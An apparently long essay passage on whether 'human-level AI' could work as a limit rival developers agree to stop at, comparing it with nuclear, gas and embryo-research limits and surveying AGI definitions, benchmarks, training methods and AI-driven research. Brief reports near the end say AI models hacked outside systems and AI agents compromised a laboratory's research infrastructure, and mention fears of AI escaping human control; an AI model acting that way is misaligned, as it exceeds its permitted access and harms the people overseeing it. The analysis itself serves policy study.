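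PoliticsHome reports that Australia interpreted its embryo laws to cover stem-cell embryo models, which effectively halted research on them there. In 2025 the ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* instead added a rule against growing the models to the point where they might survive as a baby. This is closer to a difference in kind, but it allows much more research than a 14-day limit would. Similarly, if a test for human-level AI assumes that machines acquire abilities in the same order as people, developers might find a way to build dangerous systems that never trigger it.

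### Other reasons why limits hold

Governments may have avoided nuclear weapons simply because they feared retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike. Schelling accepted that fear of retaliation kept the Americans and the Soviets from attacking each other, but he pointed out that nuclear powers also held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using its nuclear weapons, and Britain fought for the Falklands without using its own.

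The United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that fear of a wider war with Russia or China was an important reason. But officials disagreed about how large that danger was, and many supported other policies that risked war with China. She concludes that a taboo restrained even the minority of officials who didn't share it, because the weapons had become politically unusable.

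Deterrence and low military value can explain why governments held back, but they don't explain as well why the line fell between nuclear and conventional weapons. By about 1960 the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. If governments had weighed only the damage and the military benefit, one of them would probably have used a small nuclear weapon since then. Fear of escalation might have stopped them, but that fear depends on people treating even small nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. The salience of the distinction therefore seems to be part of the reason for the restraint, although it's hard to say how much.

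The limit on gas has depended more on who could retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, when their enemies had little ability to respond with gas of their own. The distinction between gas and no gas was as clear in those wars as in the Second World War, so clarity alone did not protect the victims.

Famous examples of restraint also favour Schelling's argument, because looking only at them leads people to overestimate how well clear lines hold. People still talk about the nuclear taboo, but few remember the rule, accepted by Germany in 1936 along with other naval powers, that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the passengers and crew to safety. A German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939, and Britain and the United States later abandoned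 the rule as well. The rule was simple and categorical, but following it was dangerous because a submarine that surfaced to warn a ship could be rammed or shot at.

### When a limit comes within reach

A limit that nobody can cross may look more robust than it is. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that something will happen next year if it hasn't happened in *n* years. The estimate is

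1/(*n* + 2).

By 2016 the 14-day limit had lasted 37 years since the American proposal, so the rule gives a 1 in 39 chance (about 2.6%) that somebody would break it the following year. But for almost all of that time no scientist could have broken it. If only the years when scientists could have broken it count, *n* was close to zero and the estimate was 1 in 2, which is what the rule gives when there is no evidence. Similarly, if an AI limit were agreed well before anyone could pass it, years of compliance would be very little evidence of what would happen once a laboratory could build the next system.

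Setting a limit early still has advantages. Companies and governments accept it more readily when it doesn't require them to give anything up, and governments have time to appoint inspectors and pass laws. Britain had a regulator and criminal penalties in place 26 years before the first embryos came near the limit. British scientists have had to argue publicly for a change in the law, whereas the scientific society could change its guidelines itself. A limit that AI laboratories set for themselves would be more like the guidelines.

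The tradition of not using nuclear weapons is the best evidence that rivals can keep to a limit they are tempted to break. Any nuclear power could have broken it within hours, and several fought wars in which a nuclear weapon might have helped. The limit was clear, which Schelling thought important, but governments also made it easier to keep by building other ways to defend themselves. AI developers might need something similar, such as ways to profit from the systems they already have, so that stopping doesn't leave them helpless against a rival.

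The numerical limits give less reason for confidence. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests probably held because both sides could do most of what they wanted below it, and Iran passed 20% uranium enrichment when it had reasons to and expected to get away with it. Pressure on the 14-day limit for embryo research grew soon after researchers approached it, although they stood to gain little more than knowledge and prestige by crossing it. An AI laboratory could expect to gain far more by passing human level.

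## Could two rivals agree that a system has reached human level?

"Human level" is a much less definite limit than 20% enrichment, which every government understood during the years of argument over Iran's uranium. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop companies from building machines that match people in general, but he thinks "human-level AI" describes them poorly because it leaves open which humans and which capabilities. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that whether a system counts as human-level depends on the conditions of the comparison, such as what the people and the system each have access to and how much effort goes into each one's performance. Two laboratories that both meant to stop at human level would have to settle all these questions the same way.

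### Which people, and which tasks

In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scale for AGI that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. They put the best language models of the time at the lowest level, "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The scale deliberately has no single endpoint, which helps track progress but gives rivals several equally good places to stop.

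The word "skilled" makes a large difference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults can't write software, so a system could beat the sample's median at programming and still be far worse than the median programmer and useless to a software company.

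Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and describe a system that beats the median person in all of them. If people's ranks in the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would do so. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 1 in 11. Burnell and colleagues also consider a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, which only about 1 person in 100,000 would match under the same assumptions. A laboratory could call a system that meets either standard "human level".

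The standard could also be a group of people. OpenAI's scale of progress included AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that DeepMind's levels do not include this.

The choice of tasks moves the line even further. Calculators passed people at arithmetic long ago, so a limit on beating people at even one task would already have been broken. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and counting tasks by number, hours worked or wages paid would give different answers. The list of valuable tasks also changes as AI improves, because employers stop paying people for work that a machine does almost for free.

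Even small changes of wording can matter. Aguilera Briones cites surveys, now old, in which the median forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event were 69 years apart. The median expert expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116.

### A million copies of one engineer

Suppose everyone agreed that a system was exactly as capable as one competent engineer. Its owner could still run many copies. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. If it also works ten times as fast as a person, it does the work of 42 engineers, and 100,000 copies do the work of 4.2 million. No company has ever had a workforce like that, even though each copy is at human level. Aguirre lists speed and the ability to form large, effective groups among the ways AI could surpass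 people, and thinks such groups could supplant companies or even nations.

Extra speed helps less when the work has to wait for something. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting for experiments or for other people, a team that is 100 times as fast finishes only about nine times sooner, because

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2.

Copies can also make a system more capable, as well as more productive. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem in only 1% of attempts. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

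1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Giving a system many attempts at a task works when somebody can easily recognise the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or an attempt to break into a computer. An evaluator who let the system try once would judge it far below an expert, while one who let it try 300 times might judge it the expert's equal.

An agreement to stop at human level would also have to limit the number of copies and their speed, and the phrase "human level" doesn't help rivals choose those limits. One copy at human speed is the obvious choice, but nobody could run a business with that. Above one copy, 10,000 is no more natural a limit than 20,000.

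### Scoring an uneven set of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace the vague idea of AGI with a score. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence psychologists developed from a century of mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

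| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

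Researchers call such a profile jagged. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so its total depends heavily on the weight given to each ability. Someone who counted only its three best abilities would give it 97%, and someone who judged it by its weakest would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, which they compare to amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. This is a good way to describe a system, but rivals would still have to agree on how to combine the ten scores before they could use them to set a threshold.

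Even a full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the tests, not an ordinary person, and many people with degrees would fall short. The sample questions are in English, and the authors acknowledge that they are not culturally neutral. One asks who the president of the United States is. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably want different questions, which could produce a different score. The authors also leave the marking to human judgment and expect different graders to reach different totals. If two laboratories each did their own marking, they would again have the private measurement errors that make a threshold slip.

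The rivals could also disagree about what counts as the system. Developers make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long documents to work from, and for its factual mistakes by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the odd consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. A laboratory could stop training at the agreed level and exceed it a month later by adding better tools to the same model.

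Performance is uneven within abilities too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas where errors are common, and says a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure. It cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Two honest evaluators who picked different tasks could therefore reach different verdicts.

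### When a vague word is clear enough

A system that can do only one task out of 10,000 as well as a person is not at human level. It also seems absurd that one more task could ever make the difference between being at human level and not. But anyone who accepts that step 9,999 times has to conclude that a system that can do all 10,000 tasks still isn't at human level. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the original version was about how many grains of sand make one.

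People often use vague words successfully. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but most cases are easy to judge. On one common philosophical account, a vague statement is clearly true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, and clearly false if it is false on all of them. By any reasonable definition, a pocket calculator is below human level in general ability, and a system that did everything better than every living person would be above it.

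Rivals could keep to a vague limit if AI moved quickly from clearly below human level to clearly above it, or if they all stayed well back from the unclear region. Uneven progress makes that region wide, because an AI system can be far ahead of people in one respect and behind them in another. If AI's abilities passed the median adult's one at a time between 2020 and 2035, then for fifteen years, whether it had reached human level would depend on how the term was defined.

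They might instead put the limit at one edge of the unclear region. AI passed the lower edge, where it first beats people at something, decades ago. A limit at the upper edge, where AI has caught up with people at everything, would allow a system that was vastly superhuman in nine abilities as long as it lagged in the tenth. A laboratory could stay within that limit indefinitely by leaving out long-term memory on purpose.

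Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about AI will settle whether a system has reached human level. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term like "art" or "democracy" that people can't stop disputing because when they apply it they are also making a value judgment. Companies, investors and regulators all have something to gain from calling a system AGI or refusing to, and whoever controls the definition decides when AGI has arrived.

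### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to base a contract on this kind of threshold. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI could potentially change or end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could make that declaration, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried it would do so too early.

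The companies had reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check a profit figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit doesn't measure intelligence, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the decision on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The panel would make the threshold workable in the way an inspector does, because it would give both companies a single answer even if its members found the question hard.

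The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI said that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Simon Willison, a software developer who had been following changes to the AGI clause on his blog, concluded that it was dead (Willison 2026). The same amendment capped the total payments and ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, so the companies may have had other reasons for dropping the clause. Still, two companies with good lawyers and a shared interest in continuing to work together chose a fixed date over a judgment about AGI. Rivals who suspected each other of racing would find such a judgment harder to accept.

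### Behind us or ahead of us?

By December 2026 AI was far past people in some fields. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. Since then AI systems have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In cybersecurity, models can break into hardened test networks without human help. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

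The weaknesses are harder to establish. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, a paper dated August 2026, finds that AI still has clear cognitive gaps and often fails at tasks that look easy. It suggests that the cause is the training data, which mostly records what people write and do and omits many of the mental processes behind it. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is weaker evidence, because it is more than a year old and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Nobody has good measurements for some abilities. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows).

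Different readings of "human level" therefore put the line in different places.

| Reading | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| As good as an ordinary adult at some intellectual tasks | Passed long ago |
| As good as the best specialists in at least one field | Passed |
| As good as a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Passed |
| As good as a well-educated adult in every mental ability | Open to dispute |
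| Better and cheaper than people at almost every job, including physical ones | Not reached |

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definitions, the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under Morris and colleagues' levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' score, or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Newer systems might change some of these results. He also chose and scored the definitions himself, so another researcher might get different results, but it would be surprising if all the definitions agreed.

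OpenAI's leaders have spoken as if AI has roughly reached human level. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. In November, Brockman and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence, assuming that AI will go past human level.

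Two rivals could easily disagree without either lying. Suppose a leading laboratory has a system that outperforms every mathematician but forgets what its users taught it last week. The leader says the system is below human level and keeps developing it. A follower says a system this good at mathematics has obviously passed human level, so the leader has broken the agreement. Each can cite a serious published definition that it chose to suit its own position.

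Ambiguity about what "human level" means has the same effect as measurement error. Suppose that a share *q* of the reasonable readings put a system past human level, and that each laboratory independently adopts one reading. They disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% when *q* is 1/2. A laboratory whose own reading is "not yet" can be only 1 − *q* sure that its rival agrees. With the payoffs in the earlier table, it needs to be two-thirds sure, so it can't safely restrain itself once more than a third of the readings put the system past human level, well before most of them do.

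The laboratories could avoid this by negotiating a single written definition. The governments that chose 150 kilotons showed that negotiators can settle on a limit nobody would have guessed. But the laboratories' definition would have to specify the people, tasks, tools, speed and number of copies, and might run to dozens of pages. It would lose most of the simplicity that made human level attractive, and the laboratories could just as well negotiate a different limit.

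### A milestone that passed and a word that changed

People once had a simpler test for human-level machines. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. For decades this was the best-known milestone in the field. OpenAI recalled in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" and that daily life kept going.

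Nobody had promised to do anything when a machine passed the Turing test, so the muted reaction doesn't prove that people would ignore a line they had agreed on. Inspectors watching for the event would have noticed it. But the test was famous, simple and about as close to "human level" as a test could be, and that wasn't enough to make developers stop or even pause to discuss it.

The terms for AI beyond human level have also become less clear. On 23 September 2026 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of the United States Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. Six days later President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already pointed out that the phrase was a term of art. According to Stanciuc (2026),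 in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the only consultation the order cites is an online poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

The order did not change what the law covers. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new name keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An email spam filter fits that definition. Existing laws and contracts keep the old term for now, but the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Wiley warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards.

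People in the industry still use "superintelligence" in the older sense, as Altman and Brockman did two months after the renaming. But an American official could now read a promise not to build superintelligence as a promise not to build any AI, or as one that every company had already broken. Before accepting such a promise, a foreign government would have to ask which meaning the Americans meant.

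## Is there a natural break at human level?

A vague phrase works better as a limit if something recognisable happens near the point it describes. Embryologists could keep to a 14-day limit on growing human embryos partly because the primitive streak appears at about that time. Rivals in AI would have a similar marker if, at human level, AI's abilities stalled or jumped, developers needed a different method to make further progress, or AI's effects on the world changed.

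### A narrow band on a long scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees and continues well past Einstein. In everyday life they seem to be at opposite ends of the scale, but both have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee's brain differs from either of theirs far more than theirs differ from each other. An AI that took decades to match the village idiot might therefore pass Einstein very soon afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same warning in a 2015 talk, saying "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*.

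A narrow band would both help and hurt a limit at human level. Rivals would have little time to argue about unclear cases, because AI would soon be clearly above human level. But a laboratory trying to stop inside the band could easily miss it, since one model might be well below human level and the next far above it.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the argument from similar brains is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank, and a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. Making a car fast is much harder for someone who is building one from scratch and has just reached two miles an hour. Similarly, harmful mutations may explain much of the variation in human intelligence, and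 they would produce a wide range of ability even if the underlying design were hard to improve.

The historical record mostly supports her. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects cases of machines moving through the range of human performance, and the group later measured several more, including image classification (AI Impacts, 2020), Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020).

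| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to better than anyone | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Lesser champion to better than the best | 2 or 3 years |

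The two short times cover only part of the human range, and most of the long times come from games, which may not be typical.

Chess gives the best view of what happened at human level, because ratings continue past the best human players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program was rated roughly 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006, when programs overtook the highest-rated human, and 3558 in 2020. The top program rating therefore rose by about 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 a year afterwards. The earliest rating is a rough estimate, but the two rates are close enough that nobody could have worked out the best human's rating from the programs' ratings alone.

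Scott Alexander, a blogger who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, tried to reconcile it with these slow crossings in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*. He suggested that people may be so far beyond other animals that the differences among people are large too. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady rate would spend almost four-fifths of the time between mouse and Einstein inside the human range. But he also worried that if evolution raised intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb mostly needs more hydrogen.

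Yudkowsky and Alexander both place every mind on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that even predictions of exponential growth in intelligence can depend on such a scale, because they need a single quantity that grows. An AI with uneven abilities passes people at different times in different abilities. Alexander considered this as another explanation for AI's slow crossings of the human range. A self-driving car with faster reflexes than any driver but worse judgment on ice may average out somewhere in the human range for years.

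### Fourteen months in mathematics

A more recent crossing was much faster. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Epoch later recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved.

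Some of the final jump in scores came from corrections to the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7, so even a perfect mathematician might have lost marks on the old version. GPT-6 Astra's score on the new version, which has 41 private problems, means it missed one.

It is also hard to say where humans fall on this scale. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a test in which about forty outstanding students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which is above human level by the first measure and below it by the second. No individual knows enough branches of mathematics to solve most of Tier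 4, so AI probably passed the best single mathematician on it well before September 2026. Almost everybody would score zero, so those fourteen months cover only the top of the human range, whereas the 49 years in chess start with beginners.

AI kept improving after it ran out of problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with a broad range of results that an unreleased model had obtained on open problems. Testing did change at the edge of human knowledge, because evaluators could no longer compare an answer with a known one. They need another kind of check, such as a program that verifies proofs, and many subjects have no comparable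 check.

### Real jumps and apparent ones

Average rates can hide sudden jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the models' answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

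Schaeffer's point is easy to see with a problem that takes ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of such problems, because

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of ten-step tasks. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

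Later research suggests that some jumps are real, at least in small models, because they remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, during training, models began to improve on multiple-choice exams only once their error at predicting text had fallen below a certain point. The same threshold appeared when the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that had been trained to do addition from different random starting points. On numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures.

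Sudden jumps in ability don't mark human level. Wei and colleagues' definition concerns the point where a model starts to do better than chance, which is when it begins to learn a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the improvements as specific to each task. On some tasks, a model could jump from below human level to above it between one version and the next. That would make it harder to stop at human level without making human level any easier to recognise.

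A score can also jump without any change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning.

### Why imitation might level off

Human level could still be a natural limit for one way of building AI. Developers begin by training a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. Suppose that 70% of people answer a certain question correctly and the other 30% all make the same mistake. For each answer it sees, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to that answer. If it puts 70% on the correct answer, its average penalty is

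−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

If a model puts 99% on the correct answer and 1% on the mistake people sometimes make, its average penalty is about 1.39. A model that puts more probability on the correct answer than people's own choices justify is worse at predicting them. This kind of training rewards a model for matching people, including their mistakes, and doesn't reward it for doing better than they do.

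Reinforcement learning on checkable results has no such ceiling. The model attempts a task, a program checks whether the attempt succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to success, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Early versions of AlphaGo, the Go program made by the AI company DeepMind, started by learning from human games. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. That October DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself. Grace records that it beat the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100.

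This difference suggests limiting the training method instead of the score. "No training on results" is a qualitative limit, like "no gas". Developers who accepted it would not have to agree whether a system had reached the level of the median adult or the best expert, because they would expect the method to keep AI near human performance.

A few researchers have proposed imitation-bounded systems, which are meant to stay near human performance because they copy people. The most developed proposal is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture wanted to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", so that people could tell in advance what a system can't do. It thought this would be far simpler than giving an unlimited system good aims. The system would reason roughly as people do. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details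 because other developers were racing. A later page on its website described systems assembled from parts, each trained for a specific and predictable task, with language models used sparingly.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed deliberate handicaps, such as limiting the computing power a system can use for arithmetic. Another design is a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Arbital's *Against mimicry* calls this idea more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed. One difficulty is that small errors in copying can matter a great deal, so a robot that moves its hands almost exactly as a surgeon would may still cut an artery.

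### How an imitator can get past people

An imitator can beat every person it learned from by combining what they know. In the example above, a model that always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability will be right every time, although only 70% of people are. If it does this across every subject, it can answer more questions correctly than anyone alive. Epoch AI wrote that the models it tested in 2025 were already vastly more knowledgeable than the most erudite mathematician. It also found that they were faster, with o4-mini taking between 5 and 20 minutes on each problem, while the people who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

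Human writing also contains facts that people observed rather than worked out. A chemist who reports a new compound's melting point, for example, has read it off an instrument. To predict that number, a model would have to understand the compound better than the chemist did. Some of the mathematics published in 2026 also came from AI systems, so a model trained on the mathematical literature from now on will partly be imitating machines that are better than people.

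An imitator is also a convenient starting point for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that owned one could train it further on checkable results. From outside, this would look much the same as imitation training, because both happen on chips in a data centre, but the laboratory can tell them apart. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its records show a sharp drop in the computing power used for that kind of training (OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, 2026). An inspector with access to such records could probably check whether a laboratory was complying with a ban on reinforcement learning.

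The same records show how work can shift to models that a limit doesn't cover. In August OpenAI put extra restrictions on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

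For developers at the frontier, though, a ban on reinforcement learning comes too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as combining advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that he became confident in mid-2023 that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. To return to "none", the leading laboratories would have to withdraw their best products and give up the method behind much of their recent progress. European armies had to give up much less when they agreed not to use gas. If developers only limited how much reinforcement learning they did, they would again have to choose a number.

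### When AI does AI research

Even if abilities rise smoothly and methods stay the same, progress could speed up once AI matches human AI researchers. The pace of AI has depended on how many good researchers there are and how fast they work. Thousands of copies of an AI as good as those researchers could do the work, and each new system would help to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly advances beyond people's ability to control it.

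Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and that each new generation of AI doubles its speed. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the last, generations arrive at a constant rate. If each takes only 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. A first generation that took a year would be followed by one that took nine months, then one that took less than seven, and an infinite series of generations would fit into four years, though physical limits would end it sooner. If each generation took three times as much work, the intervals would lengthen and there would be no explosion, even with all research automated.

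As long as people do part of the research, they slow down the rest. The table assumes that AI does its share 100 times as fast as people did and that the remaining work takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

When AI takes over half the work, the pace only doubles, but taking over the last tenth raises it from 9 to 100 times the original pace. The turning point would be sharp if AI learned the last few tasks soon after the others. It would be gradual if those tasks were hard to automate, or if something other than labour, such as the supply of chips for experiments, limited the pace.

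### How far AI had sped up its own development by 2026

OpenAI published the most detailed figures on 6 September 2026. Until June, its research staff worked more hours than their coding agents did. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

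These numbers measure activity, and research may not have sped up by nearly as much. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power than in 2025. It expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

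People were still doing those tasks. They set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to continue training a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI had automated a good deal of the work but was not close to the table's steep last rows. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after the intern. That would give governments very little time to negotiate a treaty, though the change would seem gradual to a laboratory watching it week by week.

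Pachocki expects the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He also thinks that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. An AI could take over AI research while it was still worse than most people at raising a child or repairing a roof. The turning point therefore comes when AI matches AI researchers, and a laboratory could pass it with a system below human level under most of the broader definitions. Developers can also aim for that point. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes self-improvement and automating safety research.

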